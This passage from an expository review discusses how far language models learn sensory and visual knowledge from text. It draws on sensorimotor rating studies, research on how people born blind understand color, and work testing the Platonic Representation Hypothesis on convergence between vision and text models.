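| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
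| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Images may have helped GPT-4, but most of its improvement over earlier models probably came from better use of text. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on hearing and much worse on sight. In the similarity study, GPT-4's advantage over the earlier models was 0.15 for color, about the same as for pitch (0.16) and taste (0.16), where images should matter less. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, found that multimodal models were no better than others at rating how visual words are. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion that models struggle with the senses, but it also shows that a model can reach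 GPT-4's level on these ratings without images.

Taste and smell avoid much of this problem, because no model in these studies could taste or smell. Images may help a little, for example by showing which things people eat, but they contain no flavors or odors. On both senses, GPT-4 matched people's average ratings about as well as two groups of people match each other. The result for smell is especially surprising. *AromaGen* (2026) describes a long-standing assumption that smells are hard to put into words, since English speakers seldom talk about odors, have few words for them and struggle to name familiar ones. It also cites evidence that the relations GPT-4o finds among smells correlate with human judgments. When people sniffed a scent and described it, however, a language model had only limited success in identifying it.

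The errors suggest how models arrive at their ratings. Lee and colleagues examined words on which both GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed sharply from people. When the models' rating for a particular sense was far off, it was too high about three-quarters of the time. The models rated "nostril" high for smell, although people don't normally smell a nostril, and "clothier" high for touch, apparently because clothiers handle fabric. They also rated "saline" high for taste, which fits its definition as salt water, but people mostly know it as a medical fluid. People thought of bread and gave "wheat" a high taste rating, while the models did not. In each case, the models' answer is related to the right facts but not to how people usually encounter the thing.

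### Predicting the ratings from static embeddings

Static word embeddings also contain much of the information in these ratings. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from Mandarin speakers on the same 11 dimensions. For 2,859 of the words, they had embeddings computed from Chinese web pages and news. They fitted a linear probe for each dimension, the same kind that recovers latitude from place names, and tested it on words left out of the fitting.

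The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The probe predicted a taste rating of 3.0 for "breakfast", which people rated 4.5, and an interoception rating of 3.6 for "longing", which people rated 4.2. Similarities between words across all 11 ratings were also partly recoverable, with a correlation of 0.54. Chen and colleagues chose static embeddings because a large language model might have been trained on images or on text containing published norms.

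The probe learned from thousands of human ratings, while GPT-4 answered without any examples, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the probe's result shows that text contains much of the information, since a linear formula can extract it from static embeddings. GPT-3.5, a far more powerful text-only model, still did badly when asked directly.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did something similar for 34,110 English words and phrases in *Words that make SENSE*. Their small neural networks were typically off by about 0.63 points on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with about 0.84 for always guessing the average rating. The networks' errors were smallest for taste and smell, the two senses on which the Chinese predictions correlated worst with people's ratings. These findings are compatible because most words have almost nothing to do with taste, and more than 80 percent of the Chinese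 words scored below 1 on it. A prediction near zero is therefore rarely far off, but ranking hundreds of words that barely relate to taste is hard and not very meaningful.

The English predictions extended to some invented words. The network predicted the highest possible hearing score for "crilollering", for example. Gupta and colleagues asked 281 students which nonsense words best suited each sense or part of the body, and the students' choices correlated with the predictions on six of the 11 dimensions, including hearing and interoception but not smell or touch. Some of what the network learned must therefore come from how words are spelled.

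### What a low rating shows

Conde and colleagues asked eight models to rate words on the Lancaster senses. The models' ratings agreed with people's much less than they did on non-sensory features. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "lemon" 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while people gave it 4.45 and GPT-4o gave it 4.49. The researchers suggest that low scores may reflect the models' lack of embodied experience. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o lacks embodied experience too and still rated "lemon" much as people did. It is also hard to believe that Gemma didn't learn from its training text that lemons taste sour. A better guess is that the smaller model failed to turn this knowledge into a rating on the requested scale.

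An experiment with fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, supports this guess. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on others (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*). They measured how closely the model matched people on which words had similar profiles. Fine-tuning raised this correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's similarity to people on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

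Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's representations were reorganized. But they measured only its ratings, so it may mainly have learned to use the scale as people do. Ratings of 2,400 words contain no direct information about what other words mean, so the model must already have had most of the information it needed to rate the others. Some of that information may have come from images, since GPT-4o-mini is multimodal, but sight was its worst dimension before the extra training, with a correlation of −0.08.

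The format of the training data mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the model on human judgments written as questions and answers instead of ratings, it improved only slightly at rating. Poor performance on a rating task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, and improvement after training may not carry over to other tasks.

### Ratings and spontaneous associations

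A rating question specifies which sense to consider. To see what models mention without that cue, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models abstract nouns and asked for the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colorful painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. A separate model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether the models and people drew on the same categories for the same words.

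The models agreed poorly with people. On 293 nouns, no model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. A second experiment with 236 abstract words had a similar result, with an estimated correlation of 0.91 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. Training on images didn't help either, since the two best models on the 293 nouns, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, are text-only.

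The human figures make the gap look larger than it is, because they compare one group's average with another's, while a model run ten times is more like one person asked ten times. If about 30 people answered for each word, as in the second experiment, the standard formulas imply that one person's answers would correlate with the group's average at only about 0.48. The best model in that experiment scored 0.36, which is much closer to 0.48 than to the 0.91 correlation between groups. The model still falls short, especially since averaging ten runs should remove some of the noise found in a single person's answers.

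The models also scored only 0.29 to 0.53 on concrete words, while groups of people again agreed at over 0.9. This casts doubt on Chlapanis and colleagues' description of the problem as specific to abstract concepts. They attribute the models' preference for verbal associations to training on word prediction, and doubt that larger models or more text will remove it. Later tuning could also be a cause, because companies train models to give helpful, informative answers, which may favor definitions over personal feelings. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

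The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how closely 751 nouns relate to 14 named dimensions, such as color, sound, emotion and time. The best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76. The researchers reported a human ceiling of 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models are either near or at the ceiling.

Larger models did much better on the sensory ratings, including models trained only on text. The average correlation for color, shape, sound, touch, and taste or smell rose from −0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. For Qwen3, it rose from 0.32 with 4 billion parameters to 0.81 with 8 billion, but the version of Qwen3 8B trained on images scored only 0.30. The multimodal Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in the study, 0.89. These results go against the broad conclusion, drawn from 2023 models,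 that models without grounding fail to recover sensory features.

Larger models were not reliably better at rating movement. Llama's score fell from 0.53 to 0.50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, scored 0.12. This agrees with the weak motor results in the Lancaster norms, but it is based on a single dimension, "self-motion", which a model could easily interpret differently from people.

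Models represent some information about the senses even when nobody asks for it. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two Gemma 3 models as they listed properties, using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. They found features that tracked human ratings on nearly all the dimensions, sometimes better than the models' own ratings did. Strengthening a feature linked to the senses raised the share of sensory and movement-related properties by about 5 percentage points. Gemma 3 is multimodal, so training on images may account for some of these features. Still, a model can evidently contain sensory information without using it as often as people do.

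An accurate rating shows that a model has information about human experience and can apply it when a question names the sense. Someone who has never smelled ambergris could rate its smell sensibly after reading about perfume, and a reader couldn't tell from the rating how they knew. Accurate ratings also don't show how much this knowledge affects what a model writes about art or justice when nobody has asked about the senses.

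## What people born blind learn from language

People born blind provide a natural experiment on what language can teach when one sense is missing. They hear sighted people talk about sunsets, ripe bananas and matching clothes, but they have never seen a color. Color is the clearest case because a blind person can learn shape, size and texture by touch but can't feel or hear color. The philosopher John Locke argued in 1690 that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact while thinking that "yellow" meant the flower's texture.

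### The color wheel

In the 1970s the psychologists Shepard and Cooper gave people every pair of nine color names and asked how similar the two colors were. A program then turned the judgments into a map. The map from 14 sighted adults was the familiar color wheel. The map from six adults born blind had only two clumps, one of warm colors and one of cool colors.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, got a different result from a larger group: 16 students who were blind by the age of six months, 16 who lost their sight at about 15 on average, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked the 36 pairs of names from most to least similar. The early-blind group also produced a color wheel, swapping only gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the wheel accounted for only 44 percent of the variation in their judgments, compared with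 79 percent for the sighted students. The figure was 83 percent for one early-blind student and 8 percent for another. People can evidently learn the color wheel without seeing, but many don't learn it well.

The early-blind students didn't seem to need a memorized sequence, such as the order of the rainbow, to produce a good color wheel. Five said they had used one, but the ten who said they had not used one produced an equally good wheel. They told Marmor that they had picked up what they knew about color from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

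In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper report that color-blind participants produced the normal color wheel when they judged color names, but that the wheel collapsed along the red–green direction when they judged the colors themselves. So they knew relations between the names that they couldn't see between the colors. One participant who could not distinguish hues at all also came fairly close to people with normal vision. The totally blind participants all fell outside the normal range, so these results still conflict with Marmor's on how well blind people typically do.

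### Color facts and color understanding

A 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people (Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Only about half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought that two strawberries, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same color than two cars. That judgment requires some grasp of why things have the colors they do, such as that color matters to a stop sign's function but not to a car's. These results are close to the opposite of what Locke expected, which was that blind people would learn isolated facts about color without understanding it.

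Blind people also know that colors shade into one another. *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* tested this with 20 blind and 15 sighted adults, who rated how natural it sounds to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found the word most natural for two red objects and least natural for two objects of quite different colors.

Someone can know a fact about color and still make little use of it. In a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues, blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider color when judging how similar objects are. Even blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow showed this difference. Language models can also have information and make little use of it.

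### What blind people know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared color with other aspects of appearance. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. The second column of the table shows how easily sighted people could describe their piles, with higher scores when they used fewer words and agreed on them. The other columns show correlations between sortings.

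| Sorted by | Ease of description | Blind group with sighted group | Blind individual with sighted group | Sighted individual with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Color | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Sighted participants sorted animals into white, pink, gray and black-and-white piles, but blind participants did not. Both groups agreed on broad differences in size, such as elephants being bigger than cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows.

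Part of the gap may have little to do with appearance. The blind participants rated animals as less familiar, and they also differed from the sighted participants when sorting animals by diet, which people can learn without seeing the animals. Animals seem to be an unusually hard subject. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), blind and sighted people judged how similar words are in meaning. The two groups' judgments shared 87 percent of their variation for verbs about the mouth, but only 47 percent for mammals and 37 percent for birds.

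### Memorized descriptions or inference

Kim and colleagues used the animal study to test two ideas about how blind people learn what things look like. The results fit the idea that they work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, which predicts that they should do best on shape and texture. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it probably has wings and feathers, but not that it is pink. If blind people instead mainly remembered what sighted people tell them, they should do best on color, because it is the easiest to describe.

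The blind participants' mistakes also fit the idea that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30 percent said that elephants do, as one would guess from knowing that these are mammals. Almost all the sighted participants said "skin". When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

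The first part of this argument has a weak point, because people don't necessarily mention what is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colors of the same 30 animals (*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, 2019). For 23 of them, the color mentioned most often was not the animal's usual color, as in "white elephant". The same reporting bias links bananas with green in books. Blind people could therefore be learning from descriptions and still know little about animal colors, because the descriptions they hear are misleading.

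But blind people don't simply repeat the most frequent pairing of animal and color. Kim and colleagues point out in their *Reply to Ostarek et al.* (2019) that the blind participants named animals' usual colors more often than unusual ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that listeners interpret what they hear. Someone who says "this crow is white" is probably mentioning the color because most crows aren't white. Ostarek and colleagues' count weakens the argument from ease of description, but it doesn't explain why blind people think hippos have fur.

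### Word statistics or inference

The subtitle search counted only direct pairings of an animal with a color. Static word embeddings draw on many more associations, and Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, argue that the embeddings contain much of what blind people know. Similarities between the embeddings of animal names correlated with how people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and color. The embeddings also did better than chance at matching animals with scales, skin, fur or feathers. Lewis and colleagues add that inferring an animal's appearance from its kind can't be the whole explanation, because blind people first have to learn which animals are birds, information the embeddings also contain.

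In *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Kim and colleagues agree that language is a key source but doubt that people learn from it the way embeddings do. On every aspect of appearance, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings. The embeddings also produced mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is good evidence against these embeddings as a model of human learning, but weaker against word statistics in general, since larger models trained on more text make fewer such mistakes.

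The two explanations also overlap more than the exchange suggests. Nava and Wyart showed that word statistics alone are enough to sort concepts into nested categories. If an embedding places "ostrich" among the birds, it can link ostriches with feathers even if no sentence in its training text does. This gives the same result as inference from kind, without a separate reasoning step. It is harder to tell whether a learner also represents causes, such as the reason a candy maker would use many colors.

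Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various objects are likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Being colorful serves a purpose for the first object in each pair but not the second. Both blind and sighted people estimated more colors for the first object, by about the same amount. The blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful it is for each object to be colorful. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and colors attract a child's attention.

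These explanations are evidence that blind people can reason about causes, but word statistics could also explain the estimates. "Fairy tale" probably occurs near "colorful" and "illustrated" more often than "manual" does, and Hauptman and colleagues did not test how well embeddings predict the answers. The helpfulness ratings came from sighted people, and their knowledge of how colorful the objects are may have influenced them. Invented objects are a better test, since nobody can have heard about their colors. Kim, Bedny and colleagues included some in 2021 and again found that blind and sighted people made similar inferences.

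Word statistics have a clearer advantage in explaining associations that don't follow from what a thing is or does. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. It is hard to see how someone would infer this from a theory of color.

Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, analyzed ratings in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people had placed nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. For each scale, the researchers drew a line between the embeddings of the two end words and measured where each color word fell along it. With embeddings trained on fiction, a shift of one standard deviation along the line predicted a shift of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's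 ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These embeddings predicted the ratings better than those trained on speech or on far larger collections of web text, perhaps because novels often use phrases like "green with jealousy".

To find the source of the associations, van Paridon and colleagues removed sentences from the fiction and trained the embeddings again. Removing every sentence that contained both a color and one of the scale words made almost no difference, just as the circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the direct links between months. The predictions became much weaker when van Paridon and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned things people associate with both a color and an adjective, such as a banana for "yellow" and "ripe". They don't report removing an equal number of random sentences, so some of this weakening may come from having less text.

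Neither route can supply an arbitrary fact that people seldom mention. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, and Hauptman and colleagues note that they could only have learned this because someone said so.

### From blind people to text-only models

The color results are the most relevant to language models. A person who has never seen can learn from language that orange is closer to red than to blue, so what people say and write must contain this information. Text-only models provide independent evidence that it does. The good results for shape are less relevant to models, because blind people can also feel a cat, a feather or a toy elephant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that touch could explain part of the difference between the shape and color results.

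Several recent studies suggest that touch makes up for some of what blind people miss. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) found that blind people associate words with touch more strongly than sighted people do. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), participants conveyed words by gesture alone. Blind people produced gestures as often as sighted people did for objects they could handle, but less often for animals and for objects too large to handle.

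Even blind people's knowledge of color rests partly on other experience. They have worn clothes, eaten candy and searched for a particular booklet, so they have some idea of what colors are for. They can also ask what someone means and be corrected, which a model learning to predict text cannot. So these studies show that language can replace sight for many purposes in a person who hears, touches, moves and talks with others. Research on deaf people may support a similar conclusion about hearing, but it concerns people who can see. Together, the two sets of findings don't show that language could replace every sense at once, because each group may understand descriptions of the missing sense by relating them to the senses it has.

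Comparing models with people born blind can also underestimate the models, which are trained on far more text than any person reads and retain more of it. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identifies aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, whereas half of the blind participants in the earlier work did not call bananas yellow. The text a model is trained on may contain facts that blind people rarely pick up.

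Hauptman and colleagues also gave GPT-4 their test of how many colors things have. On the differences within pairs, its answers correlated at 0.60 with blind people's and 0.23 with sighted people's. Hauptman and colleagues call the version they used text-only, although GPT-4 is multimodal. If training on images had shaped its answers, we would expect them to resemble sighted people's more. With only 30 pairs, though, the difference between the two correlations could be partly due to chance.

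Marmor also distinguished between knowing how color names relate to one another and knowing which things they apply to. The early-blind students had learned how the names relate, but Marmor expected that if they suddenly gained sight, they would not be able to point to something red.

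## Whether text models and vision models arrange the world alike

Researchers can also compare a text-only model with a model trained only on images. The vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures it treats as alike get similar lists. A language model does the same with captions. If the two models group the same things together, even though neither was trained on the other's kind of data, both must have learned structure that images and text share.

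### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts that such agreement will keep growing. The hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a model that gets good enough at predicting either has to represent the events behind them.

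Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect text and vision models to develop similar representations. The more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the hypothesis is right, a language model would acquire some visual grounding without any images, and adding images would mainly reduce the amount of data it needs.

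"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a mathematical argument based on PMI, the measure of association that explains the circle of months. It shows that when a model learns which observations tend to occur close together, the similarity between two observations in its representation ends up equal to their PMI. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and different events never produce the same ones, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences. Their PMI values are therefore identical, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities.

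Real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that no description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to agree only to the extent that the pictures and text contain the same information.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" includes a small test using color. It counts which colors occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The resulting pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, which measure how much more often two colors occur together than chance would predict, produce a layout roughly like CIELAB, a color space based on human perception. Color words in RoBERTa produce a roughly similar layout, but the two may have different causes. Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so similar shades appear side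 by side, and that doesn't explain why "orange" would appear near "red" in text.

### Counting shared neighbors

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbor score. Take a collection of pictures with captions. For each item i, find the k pictures that the vision model represents most similarly to picture i, and the k captions that the language model represents most similarly to caption i. The item's score is the share of neighbors that appear on both lists:

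score(i) = (number of items on both lists) / k

The two models' score is the average over all items. In an invented example with k = 5, one item is a photo of a red car by the sea, captioned "1965 Ford Mustang at Big Sur".

| Other item in the collection | Among the 5 nearest pictures | Among the 5 nearest captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mustang at a car show | yes | yes |
| Sports car on a mountain road | yes | yes |
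| Red van at the same angle | yes | no |
| Red motorcycle on a beach | yes | no |
| Coast road at sunset | yes | no |
| Mustang engine | no | yes |
| Ford factory in 1965 | no | yes |
| Map of Big Sur | no | yes |

Two of the five neighbors match, so this item scores 0.4. The neighbors' order and distance don't affect the score.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbors (k = 10). For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with vision models, including DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The highest score for any pair was 0.16, so about 1.6 of every ten neighbors matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement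 plus noise or mostly disagreement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. When a model uses many numbers per item and the collection is small, some measures show similarity even between unrelated representations. Larger models also have more layers, so picking the best pair of layers gives them more chances at a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

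With this correction, the trend mostly disappeared for measures that compare all the similarities in a collection at once. The correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, linear CKA. That correlation stayed at about 0.85 for the mutual nearest-neighbor score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are.

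### From a thousand captions to 15 million

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, which is a loose standard of similarity. If a collection contains only a dozen cars, both models will list most of them as neighbors of the Mustang because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find other red cars at the same angle, while the language model finds captions about Mustangs photographed from any angle, so the two lists no longer overlap even though both are reasonable.

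Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept k at 10 and enlarged the collection that neighbors came from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is about one matching neighbor for every 12 pictures. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with equally large collections, so the measure still works at that size.

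A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the score expected by chance among 15 million items. But this is weak evidence of detailed agreement, because most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the large collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed. The 15 million pairs also come from a different source than the original 1,024, so the larger size may not explain the whole drop, but the score had already dropped a great deal among one million pairs from Wikipedia.

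When Koepke and colleagues instead let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent, the score stayed about the same. The models therefore agree on broad categories however large the collection is. Stronger language models had a clear advantage when k covered the nearest 1 percent, but that advantage disappeared with ten neighbors out of a million.

Koepke and colleagues then used the original 1,024 pairs to check whether the trend from 2024 had continued in newer models. It had leveled off when they measured capability by four tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than simply using the newer models' average (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction (R² of 0.49) or by a test of commonsense sentence completion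 (R² of 0.30).

### What the models agree on

Koepke and colleagues describe text and vision models as sharing coarse structure but not fine structure. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives mostly warmth and a bat mostly echoes, and their worlds overlap only partly.

To separate coarse from fine structure, one study used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Measured by representational similarity analysis, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much as two vision models did. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing details were not the only problem.

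However, the division into coarse and fine is less clear in the rest of the ImageNet results. For pictures within the same category, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement among vision models. For category averages, it was 84 percent (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.94 for the vision models that agreed least). Detailed captions therefore brought agreement within categories close to agreement between categories, relative to what vision models achieve. Some of the disagreement in the larger collections may come from short or uninformative captions.

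Other evidence suggests that the usual measures miss details. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025) replaced correct captions with captions wrong in a single respect, such as an object's attributes or its relation to another object. These scored almost as high as the correct captions on four measures of agreement, though unrelated captions were easy to detect with all four. Yoon and colleagues blame the measures more than the models. A score computed over a whole collection will hardly change if every caption stays on its original topic.

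The models agree mainly about what a picture contains and much less about how it looks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested this with 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and their captions. It fitted linear maps, in both directions, between the language models' representations of the captions and the vision models' representations of the photographs. Turning the photographs gray or rotating them by 15 degrees did not reduce the agreement. Removing the background reduced it, and removing the objects reduced it further.

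High agreement with a vision model is therefore very weak evidence about what a language model has learned about color. The insensitivity to gray may come mostly from the vision model, since DINOv2 learns to represent altered versions of an image similarly. A language model could also have detailed information about color that this comparison misses.

He and colleagues did find some sensitivity to finer differences. People had chosen between two computer-generated images for the same caption, and the models agreed better on the images people preferred. But people may have preferred the clearer images, which would also be easier for a vision model to represent.

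### Cleaner captions

Many Wikipedia captions describe their images poorly, giving only a name or a place. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November with 21 language models, including recent ones, and several sets of captions. The table shows how strongly the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with their agreement with the vision model DINOv3.

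| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short captions written by software | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions written by people | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

With informative captions, more capable models still agree better with vision models. Caption length doesn't explain the difference, because the trend was nearly as strong after another language model summarized the detailed captions. With detailed captions, agreement also rose with scores on a science test, but it had no significant relationship with scores on a test of math word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement reflects knowledge of the world more than general ability.

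Agreement was also higher. With captions written by people, the best pairs of a vision model and a language model scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose two halves learn together to match images with captions. These pairs still scored well below pairs of two vision models or two language models, which score about 0.5.

These results are evidence against the claim that the trend has ended, but not against the result from 15 million pairs. Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbors among 1,024 items, which tests only fairly coarse agreement. To find out whether most of the drop comes from poor captions or from real differences between the models, someone would have to repeat the test with millions of good captions.

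### When convergence is provable

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved that models trained separately on images and text learn the same representation under certain conditions. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that learns to represent two views of the same thing similarly. An extra term in its training objective keeps it from representing everything identically.

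The theorem requires that each picture or text identify the state of the world it came from, and that training reach the best possible solution. The same states must also count as matching in both kinds of data, so if two photographs of a beach form a training pair, two descriptions of that beach must form one too. Finally, the best solution must be unique except for rotation, which turns the whole arrangement without changing any distance.

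The proof is that, under these conditions, training on pictures and training on texts are the same problem in two encodings, so they have the same solution. For one common type of JEPA, the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a table recording which states are paired. These are the same kind of patterns that arrange the months in a circle.

Real data don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. A caption covers only part of a photograph, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets every assumption. The theorem is still useful in practice because it shows that the choice of training pairs matters. Two people's descriptions of a beach describe the same place but share little wording. But two copies of one description with different words blanked out also share wording, so a network can match them by style or phrasing, which no photograph could reveal.

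Balestriero and LeCun tested this with texts about each of 940 million web images. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to match different texts about the same image, and trained the same network on the same texts in two other ways. The table shows mutual nearest-neighbor scores with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs.

| Text model | What it learned to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
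| 109-million-parameter network | Match texts about the same image | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Predict the next word | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Predict the next word | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text half | Match captions with images | 0.124 |
| 109-million-parameter network | Predict the next word | 0.111 |
| 109-million-parameter network | Match altered copies of one text | 0.088 |

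The small network also needed far fewer examples when it learned from matching texts. After 21.6 million training samples it scored 0.109, about the same as next-word prediction after 900 million.

The comparison with Qwen favors the small network, because its training data identified which texts described the same image, information that ordinary text doesn't contain. The training data included no images, but an image-captioning program had written two of the three texts for each image. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with reworded versions of the original web text in a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The result also varied between runs. One extra run with a different setting reached only 0.121, which lowers the average to 0.168.

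These objections don't apply to the comparison between training methods, because all three used the same texts. Pairing captions of the same photograph isn't enough to raise agreement with a vision model much, either. When Balestriero and LeCun trained a next-word predictor on such pairs in an earlier experiment, using photographs with five captions each, its agreement rose only from 0.042 to 0.043.

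### What next-word prediction keeps

A language model has to predict the exact next words. These depend on the writer's style, the grammar and the type of document as well as the scene, so a good predictor has to keep track of all of them. Balestriero and LeCun estimated how much of the strongest part of a network's representation depended on the scene rather than the particular caption. The share was 80 percent for a network trained to match captions and 61 percent for one trained to predict the next word.

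They conclude that next-word prediction is a very inefficient way to make a model agree with vision models. The experiments support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it, since a next-word predictor isn't the type of JEPA the theorem covers. Inefficiency also matters less for models trained on trillions of words. Qwen2.5 reached 0.154 without labels showing which texts described the same picture.

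A language model may also score low even though it has information about scenes. Herbst and colleagues compressed the models' representations and found that about 100 dimensions were enough to reproduce most of the agreement with vision models on the Wikipedia pairs. The language models' full representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Like representational similarity analysis, the mutual nearest-neighbor score normally uses all of them, including any that are irrelevant.

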